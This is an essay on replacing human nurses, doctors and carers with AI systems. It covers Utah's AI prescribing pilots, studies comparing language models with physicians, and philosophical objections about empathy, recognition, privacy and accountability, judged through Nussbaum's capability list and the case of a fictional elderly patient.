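# Replacing human care with AI in health settings: capabilities, patients' own goals and safety assurance

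## What it means to replace human care, and what a capability is

Health services have begun to use AI systems for work that nurses, doctors and care workers used to do. Some systems phone patients after they leave hospital, others renew prescriptions or propose diagnoses, and some keep lonely people company. Most research on these systems measures their accuracy, such as how often they name the right disease or pick the right drug. The capability approach, which comes from economics and political philosophy, offers a wider test. Under this approach, how well a person's life is going depends on what they are able to do and be, which includes being able to have relationships with other people.

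### Replacement and assistance

Replacement means an AI system does a care task that a person used to do, and no person does the task alongside it for that patient. Assistance means an AI system helps a clinician, carer or patient with a task that a person still does.

Doctors already commonly use AI to assist them. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, 81% of doctors said they used AI at work, as Southwick (2026) reports in *Ezekiel Emanuel*. They used it for tasks such as writing up conversations with patients and finding recent research.

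The Doctronic chatbot, which renews prescriptions in Utah, illustrates how AI can replace humans in a single task. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah gets around them with a "regulatory sandbox", which lets officials waive laws for companies with promising technology (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The chatbot can renew 191 common drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and that the company's own reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A doctor reviewed every order in that phase, so strictly speaking Doctronic was only assisting, although its co-founder said "the AI is still doing all the work". Replacement starts in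 the next phase, when doctors check one case in ten and no one checks the rest.

Another Utah pilot uses AI to choose a drug rather than renew one. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face, scores the acne and picks from eight skin treatments. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), doctors check the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy receives them, review those of the next 400 patients weekly, after the fact, and then review at least a tenth each month. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the state's experiment had grown to four pilots by October 2026 and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined it.

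Replacing a whole role with AI is still mostly at the planning stage. In November 2026 Oura, a maker of smart rings that track heart rate and breathing, announced that it would buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes a wearables executive on "completely autonomous self-driving doctors". It also cites experts who expect AI either to let each doctor manage more patients, which is assistance, or to remove the doctor, which would replace the role. The law mostly does not yet provide for practices without a doctor. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa did not pass early versions of a model bill to license such providers, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026).

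### Why the question is live in 2026

Legal experiments like Utah's would matter less if the systems performed poorly. On 30 April 2026 the journal *Science* published a study in which Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model built to reason step by step, against physicians. The part that drew most attention used the records of 76 real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, the model and two experienced attending physicians each assessed the cases at three points: on arrival, at first contact with a doctor, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two doctors then rated the assessments without knowing which came from the model.

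The gap was widest at triage, when patients are sorted on arrival and the least information is available. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the model gave an exact or near-exact diagnosis in 67.1% of the 76 cases (about 51 patients), compared with 55.3% (about 42) and 50.0% (about 38) for the physicians.

This is weaker evidence that AI can replace human care than the headlines suggested. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro points out that the task was to write a second opinion from text, with no patient to manage in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that nobody has analysed whether the model's errors fall mainly on elderly patients, people who do not speak English or people with unusual symptoms. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the study,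 told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that a doctor at the bedside also looks at the patient, hears hesitation in the voice and phones other people, and that the models are bad at this part of diagnosis. However, o1-preview was already an old model when the study came out, so 67% probably understates what current systems can do on the narrow task of diagnosing from text.

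Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, went much further in August 2026. With Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, he published the essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) in the medical journal *JAMA*. They reject the usual view that the best care will come from doctors using AI. They argue that language models already rival or outperform licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that fits the guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than a human alone, adding the human makes the result worse.

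The evidence for the claim about tasks is extensive, but most of it comes from artificial conditions. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises it. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges gave Google's AMIE system favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints 97% of the time, against 50% for physicians. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 hard cases, though those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the Microsoft work has since passed peer review; the conditions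 were still simulated. One of the few results from real treatment comes from a randomised trial of insulin dosing. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their dose with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary physician care.

Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim that adding a human can worsen results on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Suppose an AI system is right in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a doctor overrules it in ten. At most one of those ten can be a real error, so the doctor has turned at least nine right answers into wrong ones. The same meta-analysis found that pairing the two improved results where humans alone were better than AI. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI alone is better at the task in question, in real care. The *Science* study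 contains a milder version of the pattern. Xing notes that in one experiment on managing patients, physicians using the older GPT-4 model scored 41%, GPT-4 alone 42%, and physicians without AI 34%.

The authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and they forecast that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Two of them have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care provider, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. One of the essay's more striking figures comes from OpenAI's o3 model.

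The AMA's position is that AI should not replace physicians. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room, and denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. The AMA gives a more considered reply, and concedes more, in its framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It accepts that individual tasks will shift away from physicians and says it does not aim to preserve all of them. It insists that physicians keep certain responsibilities, including maintaining patients' trust through human connection and making decisions that fit each patient's circumstances and goals. An AI system could outperform physicians at all five of Emanuel's tasks without refuting this position, because the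 position concerns the physician's role. Its weakness is that the AMA, which has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, offers no way to find out whether a particular patient loses anything when AI replaces the physician.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, comes closer to a testable objection. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, he uses a standard scheme for assessing health care that separates structures (what a clinic has), processes (what its staff do) and outcomes (what happens to patients). Hospitals have learned from decades of work on quality that a better score on a process need not mean better care, and most of the studies behind the *JAMA* essay measure processes. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system that supported clinicians' decisions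 improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. Because the trial tested AI as an assistant, it cannot settle whether AI alone would do better, but it does show that evidence of better processes is not enough to establish better outcomes. Ranji also says that measures of quality often miss things patients care about, such as trust and communication.

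### Functionings, capabilities and thresholds

If counting correct diagnoses is too narrow a measure, the capability approach is one possible replacement. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen first set it out in the 1980s, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it into an account of what a society owes its members. Sen wanted economists to judge how well off people are by the opportunities they have, rather than by what they consume or how satisfied they feel. Nussbaum fixed a list of ten central capabilities that she holds a life with dignity requires, while Sen preferred to have people help work out which capabilities matter, as Mitchell, Husbands and colleagues (2021) note in *Challenges in developing capability measures for children and young people*.

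A functioning is something a person does or is, such as walking to the shop or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. Sen compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Both may be equally undernourished, so a survey that recorded only functionings would not distinguish them, but only the person who is fasting could choose to eat.

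Writers on the capability approach use the term "conversion factors" for the things that let a person turn a resource into a functioning. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, use the example of a bicycle. Owning one greatly widens what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but may do nothing in a desert. Conversion factors can be environmental, such as climate and geography; personal, such as physical condition or being able to read; or social, such as norms about what women may do. Nobody can therefore judge a device's benefit from the device alone, because two patients with the same app may gain quite different things from it.

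Nussbaum also needs a threshold, a minimum level of each capability below which society owes the person more. She gives government the task of getting everyone above it. Ratti and Graves admit that it is not clear where the threshold lies.

These ideas have already reached health policy. Health economists usually count benefit in quality-adjusted life years, which combine a person's state of health with the time spent in it. Mitchell and colleagues object that this measure covers only a few health functionings and leaves out what people could do if they chose. Decision-makers in England have adopted capability measures as an option for social care.

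Mrs A, an invented patient, is 81 and has come home after a hip fracture. A nurse visits her once a week. Her health service plans to replace the visits with a motion sensor and phone calls from an AI system.

Whether the change leaves Mrs A worse off depends on more than the weekly check, which may be the only task the service records as replaced. She loses everything the nurse did during the visit, including anything nobody had written down as a task. Some of this will affect her functional capabilities, which are those needed for everyday living, such as moving, washing and managing her medicines. Some may affect her relational capabilities, which involve other people, such as forming attachments or being recognised as the person she is.

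An accuracy test would measure whether the calls pick up an infection or a missed dose as often as the nurse did. The motion sensor can add a record of functionings, or at least of movement. If the record shows that Mrs A stayed indoors all week, we still can't tell whether she preferred to stay in or was afraid of the stairs, which is the same contrast Sen draws. Conversion factors also matter, since a phone call does little for someone who hears badly, and advice to walk every day helps more if a neighbour will come along.

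"No worse off" is also a different standard from the threshold. It compares Mrs A with how she was under the nurse's visits. If a weekly visit had been too little, a perfect substitute would leave her as far below the threshold as before. She could also be worse off, having lost a conversation she looked forward to, and still be above the threshold.

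## The main objections to replacing human carers, and the replies

Philosophers were debating what patients like Mrs A would lose well before an AI system was able to phone her. Most of the early debate concerned robots in nursing homes. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2009) identified four objections: AI systems don't feel anything for the patient, good care needs contact with humans, AI monitoring invades privacy, and AI care is fake. He thinks none of them justifies a blanket rejection of replacement, but that they show we need a fuller account of good care, which he develops using Nussbaum's list of central capabilities.

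### AI does not feel for the patient

This objection assumes that good care includes feeling for the patient, and perhaps that the patient feels for the carer in return. AI systems have no feelings, so they can carry out the tasks of care, but the care they give is shallow. A possible reply is that future machines will have feelings, but Coeckelbergh considers this highly unlikely and unhelpful for decisions about the near future.

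Coeckelbergh instead challenges the assumption that good care requires deep feeling. He argues that a lot of human care doesn't involve it either. The work is routine, each carer has too many patients, and professional norms call for some emotional distance. A carer who grew strongly attached to patients would also be hurt whenever one recovered, moved away or died. A critic can answer that human care could at least improve, while the machine can't. Coeckelbergh replies that machines could take over routine tasks and leave people more time for personal ones. He adds that it is arguably less degrading to be treated like a thing by a machine than by a human.

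The reply about time is a prediction about what managers will do with the hours they save. If Mrs A's health service ends the weekly visits, the nurse's hour goes to another patient, or the service keeps the money. Replacement could therefore make care warmer across a whole service but colder for the patients who lose their human carers.

### Good care needs human contact

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, and Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant, gave this objection its best-known form in *In the hands of machines?* (2006). They start from the fact that care tasks also provide company. For many frail people, the only regular human contact is with whoever washes them, feeds them or cleans the room. Australian figures they cite show that older people who live alone spend over 79% of their waking time by themselves, and several studies link a lack of social engagement to earlier death. Even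 a robot that only vacuumed the floor could therefore do harm by replacing the cleaner's visits.

Sparrow and Sparrow also connect human contact with control. When someone tells a cleaner where to put an armchair, another person treats that wish as important. A robot might move the chair just as well, but they doubt that the owner would feel the same self-respect.

The rest of their case is economic. Staff account for 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care homes, so they expect managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intend. They accept robots that help carers lift patients or carry trays as long as staff hours don't fall, but they suspect that hours usually will fall.

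Coeckelbergh agrees that social and emotional needs matter, but he objects to rejecting AI care in advance. He says we have to judge case by case whether a system does a task as well as a person. This is a fair reply to the claim that only humans can meet such needs. It doesn't answer the forecast about staffing, which isn't a claim about what machines can do in principle.

Judging each replacement separately can also miss a cumulative loss. Suppose Mrs A's service replaces her nurse, then her cleaner, then the driver who brings her pills. Each change might look harmless because other people still visit, but after the last one nobody does. In the doctoral dissertation *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, the philosopher Rand Hirmiz (2024) similarly warns about approving many "harmless" substitutes without assessing them together.

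Sparrow and Sparrow propose to settle the matter with a deliberative poll. A representative sample of older people would question both roboticists and their critics at length, then vote between robots and realistic alternatives, such as shorter visits from humans or higher spending. We would learn little from a choice between robots and no care at all. Sparrow and Sparrow predict that such a poll would reject most of the proposed uses. They admit that older people in one trial of a nursing-home robot were enthusiastic about it, though they suspect that some participants enjoyed being consulted.

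### AI monitoring invades privacy

One objection is that health services should not use systems that watch people at home, because they violate privacy, which is a fundamental principle. Coeckelbergh replies that ordinary care already intrudes on privacy, since nurses wash patients and hospitals keep medical records in databases that patients don't control. He also treats privacy as one principle among several, and doesn't see why it should override everything else if constant monitoring keeps a very ill person alive and able to take part in the community. Designers and regulators can also limit what a system records.

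Nurses intrude on patients' privacy too, but Mrs A knows when the nurse is in the house and roughly what she has seen, and can ask her to leave the room. The motion sensor works all week, and Mrs A may not know who reads the record. For other patients, a machine could be more private. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, accepts that some people would rather have a robot bathe or dress them because they find it embarrassing when a person does it.

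A health service can meet much of this objection by recording less, showing Mrs A the record and letting her switch the sensor off. Sparrow and Sparrow also worry that once the remote check works well, the people responsible for a patient may let their relationship with the patient lapse, which better settings wouldn't prevent.

### AI care is fake

Sparrow and Sparrow argue that a robot can make people feel loved only if they falsely believe, consciously or not, that it has feelings. They think this delusion is bad in itself because we have a duty to see the world as it is, though they call the failure minor. Their more important objection is that people want to be loved, and falsely believing that they are doesn't satisfy that want. They also argue that anyone who sets out to create this belief is deceiving and manipulating people, even if it makes them happy.

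Coeckelbergh replies that people mostly know they are dealing with a machine. He cites experiments with a robot copy of a child's father, in which the child knew the difference but moved her eyes as she would have with her real father. The example also supports Sparrow and Sparrow, who count unconscious reactions as part of the delusion.

Coeckelbergh then supposes that patients really are fooled and asks what would be wrong with that. He adapts a 1974 thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and what else could matter to us besides how our lives feel from the inside. Coeckelbergh's Care Experience Machine gives patients the experience of receiving all the care they need, without any human doing anything. He expects most people to object to plugging patients in,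 and he shares the intuition.

If good care were whatever makes patients feel cared for, the machine would be ideal, so it is a counterexample to any such theory. Satisfaction surveys have the same problem, since Mrs A might give the AI's calls top marks while her hip stiffened and she stopped going out. A capability account avoids this problem because it measures whether she can still walk to the shop.

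In a harder version of the case, Coeckelbergh supposes that the machine also gives patients the experience of having their capabilities back, so that Mrs A, in the tank, enjoys a walk to the shop and a chat on the way. We can say that this is bad care because restored capabilities must be real, or we can accept that a virtual good life is good. He prefers to require real capabilities, but says that this requirement adds something to the capability approach.

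The requirement may add less than Coeckelbergh thinks. If a capability is a real opportunity, Mrs A lacks the capability to walk to the shop while she is in the tank, whatever she feels. But we still need to explain why real opportunities matter more than a flawless experience of having them. He leaves that question open and suggests that perhaps all we can do is add the requirement.

Sparrow and Sparrow answer that our desires are about the world and not only about our experiences. Hirmiz cites a 2017 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven as some support for this. Most of their participants turned down the experience machine, and participants were more willing to accept variants that cut them off less from reality. Coeckelbergh can't simply adopt this answer, though, because his account doesn't measure care by whether it satisfies desires. The answer also gives someone who would happily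 use the machine no reason to refuse it.

He argues that patients must experience their capabilities as well as have them. A patient whose hip has healed but who never feels able to leave the house gains little from the treatment. He wants the capability approach to pay more attention to how patients experience their lives, and less to what managers can measure from outside. He also wants it to count what patients enjoy during care, such as an attachment to a carer, as well as their condition afterwards. He does not object to virtual tools as a means, such as a virtual reality game that brings a patient into contact with other people. He asks when others may decide what is good for a patient, but does not settle the question.

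### Does it matter that human care often fails too?

Coeckelbergh answers the objections about feeling and privacy in the same way, by arguing that human care often fails these tests too. He concludes more generally that standards high enough to exclude AI would also exclude many existing practices. This argument works against a blanket ban. If a lack of warmth were enough to make care unacceptable, we would also have to stop hurried nurses from providing it, which nobody wants.

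It doesn't show that any particular replacement is acceptable, because one poor service can still be much worse than another. Coeckelbergh partly concedes this when he says that, if the high standards are right, perhaps we should change present practices.

Sparrow adds that when human carers treat people without respect, it is widely seen as a moral failing. We can blame the carer or the manager and ask them to do better. An AI system that lacks concern for patients isn't failing in this way, because it had no concern it could have given. He also warns against reading much into older people's willingness to accept robots while the alternative is so dire. Impact Ethics' *Prove AI Can't Care First* (2025) objects to health systems that make AI the default and expect human workers to justify their jobs against it.

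So the comparison needs a stated baseline. Mrs A may lose little by switching to AI calls if a different stranger visits each week for ten minutes, but a lot if the same nurse has come for a year. The comparison should also include the human care that the service could buy with the money it spends on the AI. Coeckelbergh's argument is stronger when the current visits are worse, but bad visits are also a reason to improve human care.

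### Empathy and mutual recognition

Hirmiz gives the complaint about feelings a firmer basis in the dissertation and in a related article, *Against the substitutive approach to AI in healthcare* (2024). Hirmiz argues that empathy has effects, so care without it is worse even when every procedure goes well, and cites evidence that empathy reduces patients' anxiety and that empathic doctors get better information from them.

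The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks empathy distorts decisions. He relies on an experiment in which people heard about a girl with a fatal disease who was waiting for a treatment to ease her pain. When researchers asked what should happen, people tended to leave her where she was on the list. When researchers first asked them to imagine how she felt, they tended to move her ahead of children who needed the treatment more. Hirmiz replies that the mistake was to feel for only one of the children and base the decision on that feeling. A doctor, for example, can understand a patient's fear of needles and still insist on the tetanus shot.

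Sally Dalton-Brown, writing on AI doctors, argues that carers can manage without empathy. Her example is doctors with severe autism, who may struggle with empathy but not with care. Hirmiz answers that empathy has several parts. Autistic people may find it harder to work out what others feel, but research suggests that they often share others' feelings at least as well as other people do. An AI system without feelings can't share a patient's feelings.

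Hirmiz thinks the makers of an AI that convincingly simulates empathy face a dilemma. They can make it clear to patients that the system feels nothing, in which case patients won't feel cared for and the benefit disappears, or they can let patients believe that it cares, which is deception. The charge of deception is hard to dispute. But it isn't obvious that patients won't feel cared for if they know the system feels nothing. People cry over characters in novels, knowing they are invented, though being moved by a story isn't the same as feeling that someone cares about you. Experiments on AI empathy can test how patients respond when they know.

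Hirmiz's argument about recognition goes further. Hirmiz uses the philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo's definition, in which you recognise someone when you see them as, for example, a person whose wellbeing matters, and they accept you as a relevant judge of that. A compliment from someone whose opinion you don't respect doesn't count as recognition. Illness can make people unsure who they are, and some patients see hardly anyone except health workers. After her fracture, Mrs A may wonder whether she is still an independent woman, and it helps if the nurse clearly thinks she is. Hirmiz doubts that an AI's opinion could help in the same way, because patients will never be entirely sure that it has an inner life.

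This makes the argument depend on what patients believe, which could change. Hirmiz concedes that an AI might be capable of recognition if people came to accept its inner life as readily as they accept each other's. *The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, depends less on patients' beliefs. It argues that patients are entitled to expect mutual recognition from a clinical encounter, and that chatbots cannot provide it, although their designers make them mimic its signs. On this view, even patients who believe a chatbot recognizes them don't get what they were entitled to.

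### Care as work

Coeckelbergh later became more critical of replacement. *Artificial agents, good care, and modernity* (Coeckelbergh, 2015) lists ten working criteria of good care, including a significant amount of human contact, the involvement of family and friends, practical skill learned by doing, and limits on how finely managers divide the work. He concludes that machines are unacceptable insofar as they "appear as agents that take over care tasks". If patients see the machine as the nurse's tool, the nurse remains responsible for caring about them, but if it seems to have replaced the nurse, they will expect a concern that it can't give.

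A machine can easily pass a test based on appearances even if it helps to replace a human carer. Mrs A's motion sensor doesn't look like an agent, but it is part of the arrangement that ends the nurse's visits. The test needs to cover both who still does the task and how the machine looks to the patient.

His other argument, which draws on Karl Marx, is that when managers divide care into small units, carers lose control over the purpose of their work and begin to work like machines, while patients become things to process. In this sense, he writes, "the machine" arrived in health care before robots did. In 2009 he used the failings of human care to defend giving machines a chance, but here he counts the same failings against machines, because automation would take this process further. In *The ontological shift*, bin Masood (2026) similarly draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, and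 asks what kind of world AI brings into being before asking whether it works.

Mrs A's case fits this analysis quite well. Her service can replace the nurse only after it has turned the visit into a list of tasks, and anything not on the list is left out of the plan.

According to Sparrow, the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2011 that a world of robot care would deny potential carers the chance to develop important virtues and to benefit from contact with older people. Sparrow finds this plausible but has reservations about arguments of this form. The argument gives no reason to think Mrs A herself is worse off, and she might reasonably object to receiving visits for the sake of her nurse's character. Also, if Coeckelbergh is right about modern care work, many paid carers now have little opportunity to develop these virtues. The argument seems stronger for relatives and friends, who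 might stop visiting Mrs A if they trusted the AI to monitor her.

### Who answers for the decision

In October 2026, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, a senior author of the *Science* study of o1-preview, published a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on which responsibilities doctors should keep. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at tasks such as diagnosing from written cases. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), their argument is about what happens after the diagnosis.

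Parsons and Rodman argue that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and no calculation gives the single correct answer. Trials and guidelines reflect the people researchers studied, while real patients have several illnesses at once or goals that the trial didn't measure. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". To do so, a clinician must still reason about the decision and have a stake in how it turns out. Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

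Adding a human signature to an AI's decision isn't enough to meet these conditions. Most renewals in the next phase of Utah's Doctronic pilot won't meet them either, even if the company accepts legal responsibility, because no clinician will have reasoned about those renewals.

Not all doctors want to take responsibility for the outcome. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reported in November that they want legal protection when AI goes wrong. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, describes an AMA brief that gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations distinct responsibilities. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, adds that the brief targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which settle in advance who pays if a patient sues. These reports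 make it harder to assume that a doctor who is involved will take responsibility for what happens. They don't refute Parsons and Rodman, who are describing a moral role, because a doctor can take responsibility for a choice while a developer pays for a software fault.

Having a stake can also make decisions worse. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a doctor who examines a thyroid lump and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Following the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides the tool and it was right, the patient comes to harm and the doctor may face a lawsuit. The risk of a lawsuit gives the doctor a personal reason to order the biopsy, which a system with nothing to lose would not have.

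A company still can't easily replace every part of a human carer's accountability. It can investigate, pay compensation and change its software. It can also send someone to apologise to Mrs A, but that person won't have made the decision. Hirmiz calls the worst case a responsibility gap, in which no appropriate agent can be held responsible for the harm. *Why care resists coding* adds that simulated empathy can obscure who is responsible, so Mrs A might talk to a friendly voice every week and have no idea whom to complain to.

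### If the AI performed every task perfectly

In a 2015 paper, Sparrow imagines a windowless nursing home in which robots clean, lift, bathe and feed the residents. Medical staff in an Indian call centre treat them through a telemedicine robot, and relatives visit by screen. The residents chat and laugh with their robot companions and seem happy. A curious visitor who walks in is the first person from outside to set foot there in five years.

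Sparrow imagines a care home where the robots work as their engineers intended, and he still calls it a dystopia. The residents lack recognition, meaning social relations that acknowledge them as particular people and valued members of a community. They also lack respect, meaning that others give their aims equal weight. He holds that both goods consist in relationships between human beings, so better robots can't supply them. He allows that people who freely chose robot care would receive some respect from those who honoured their choice. But they would still lose recognition, and they might have chosen robots only because the alternative was neglect.

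Perfect performance would remove the objections that depend on mistakes, and much of the privacy objection if the system recorded only what it needed and Mrs A controlled the record. The deception objection would also fail if the AI was honest about what it is and patients still benefited, but Hirmiz doubts that they would.

Even if the AI worked perfectly, the objection about human contact would still hold, because a call from an AI isn't a visit from a person. The economic part of Sparrow and Sparrow's argument would get stronger, since a better machine gives managers more reason to cut staff. The objection about feeling would hold unless the machine really did feel, in which case Sparrow and Sparrow say there would presumably be nothing wrong with the substitution. Vallor's argument would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how well the machine works. Parsons and Rodman's argument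 would hold in part. A perfect system would not misjudge the odds, but somebody would still have to decide which risks Mrs A should run, and a well-chosen treatment could still end badly.

An objection can pass this test and still not outweigh the benefits of replacement. If a perfect AI replaced Mrs A's nurse, she might lose no more than a pleasant half hour each week if her daughter comes every day, but she would have no visitors if the nurse is the only person who comes.

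## Judging an AI carer by a fixed list of capabilities

How much Mrs A would lose with her nurse depends on what else is in her life, so a fair test has to look beyond the visit itself. Coeckelbergh proposes using Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, reprints in full. In brief, the ten are:

1. Life: living to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
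3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from violence, and choice in sexual and reproductive matters.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind, with the education this takes, and having pleasurable experiences.
5. Emotions: forming attachments to people and things, loving and grieving.
6. Practical reason: working out what a good life is and planning one's own.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and caring about them, and being treated as an equal without humiliation.
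8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, owning property and having fair access to work.

Nussbaum holds that everyone must reach a threshold level of all ten capabilities, and that a great deal of one can't make up for too little of another. A health service that follows Nussbaum can't defend leaving Mrs A without company on the grounds that she is now safer.

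The list stays the same for people with disabilities, even though some of them need more help to reach the threshold. Nussbaum distrusts shorter lists because people give up too easily on what someone with a disability can do. They used to assume, for example, that blind or deaf people couldn't take part in higher education. Similarly, Mrs A being 81 is not a reason to remove play from her list.

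Sometimes, though, nobody can secure all ten capabilities. According to Sharkey, Nussbaum has come to accept that some may take priority in these "tragic" cases, and Nussbaum uses two ideas from the philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit to decide which ones. A fertile functioning makes other good things easier to achieve, while a corrosive disadvantage causes harm in other parts of life. Walking again would be fertile for Mrs A because she could then get to the shop and visit her friends. A service that couldn't afford everything would therefore have a reason to pay for physiotherapy first.

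### Three questions about each capability

To reach a judgement from the list, Coeckelbergh asks what each capability means in the particular case, whether the patient has it, and whether she has enough of it. He wants patients, carers and others involved to answer these questions in practice, and expects the answers to guide their decision without settling it.

He also wants a threshold that people could reach. This is sensible, because a standard that no service could meet wouldn't help anyone choose between services. But as he points out, what people can reach depends partly on how a society organises care. If a service has already cut its nursing staff, weekly company may look unachievable, and the threshold could drop as a result.

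The health service is about to take a visitor away from Mrs A, and it should count the effects of that decision even if it has no general duty to provide company. This is one reply to anyone who objects that the service is responsible for her hip and not for her friendships. Coeckelbergh replies to a similar worry by saying that the duty falls on other people and on society as well as on professionals.

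The table below applies the three questions to Mrs A, a fictional person. It assumes that the nurse is her only regular visitor and that somebody comes when the sensor raises an alarm.

| Capability | Weekly nurse visits | AI calls and sensor | Answer from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | A fall could go unnoticed for days | An alarm could bring help the same day | Clear gain |
| Bodily health | The nurse can examine her | The AI can ask more often but can't examine her | Unclear until someone measures it |
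| Bodily integrity | The nurse can practise the stairs with her | The AI can encourage her to practise | Probable loss |
| Emotions | She may grow fond of the nurse | She may grow fond of the voice | Unclear, since attachments to things count |
| Practical reason | The nurse can help her plan her recovery | The AI may be able to do this too | Unclear until someone tests it |
| Affiliation | She talks to a person every week | She talks to no one regularly | Clear loss |
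| Senses, other species, play, control | Little effect | Little effect | Little at stake |

The two clear answers conflict, because replacing the nurse with the sensor would make Mrs A safer but leave her with less company. Nussbaum's rule doesn't allow the service to trade one for the other, as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would. If Mrs A falls below the threshold for affiliation, the service has to find her some company, however much the sensor improves her safety. It needn't keep the nurse to do this, since it could install the sensor and pay someone else to visit.

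The list is much less useful for deciding how much company is enough. One conversation a week may be too little, while daily visits from the patient's daughter would probably be enough even without the nurse. Coeckelbergh doesn't explain how to find the threshold between these cases.

Even the gain in safety from sensors and alarms is less certain than it looks. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) analysed interviews about these devices with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland. One man, whose wife had been at home to call for help when he fell, liked the idea of a device for when he was alone. A woman in her nineties who lived alone accepted that she might fall and was content to do nothing more about it. A nursing-home carer described residents who disliked the pressure mats beside their beds and contorted themselves to get out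 without setting them off.

Some of the carers also doubted that alarms would save them work, since somebody still has to answer them. So to fill in the sensor column, we need to know not only what the sensor does but also who responds and whether Mrs A wants them to. The sensor gives her an extra option if she can switch it off, but otherwise it may protect her life while giving her less say in how she lives.

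### Freedom from carers and contact with them

Some writers have used the capability approach to make a more hopeful case for machines. *The concept of social dignity as a yardstick to delimit ethical use* (Felber, Pageau and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2010 argument by Borenstein and Pearson that robots could slow a person's decline and so keep more choices open. Without such help, they argue, people may be trapped by their disabilities or have to fit in with the "whims" of their carers.

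This argument is most convincing for functional capabilities. If Mrs A needs the nurse's help to wash, she has to wash when the nurse comes. A machine that could help at any hour would let her choose the time and spare her the awkwardness of asking. But phone calls and a motion sensor can't help anyone wash, so the argument does little to support the replacement her service is planning.

Machines can also create a new kind of dependence. Felber and colleagues mention the worry that someone might program a robot to refuse other tasks until the patient has taken her medicine. A nurse could be just as insistent, but she could also recognise when to make an exception. Whether patients gain freedom depends on who sets the machine's rules and whether patients can change them.

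Borenstein and Pearson add that robots might ease feelings of isolation even if they can't offer real friendship. That would be a benefit, but affiliation means having people in one's life, and a patient could feel less isolated without that.

Sharkey is more even-handed. She sorts care robots into those that assist, monitor or keep people company, and asks which capabilities each kind could raise or lower. An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to help with walking, could improve a person's bodily integrity and so let them visit friends or go to a concert. A machine that lifts people as if they were objects could humiliate them and so lower affiliation. Monitoring robots could protect health and connect people with relatives by video, but relatives might then visit less.

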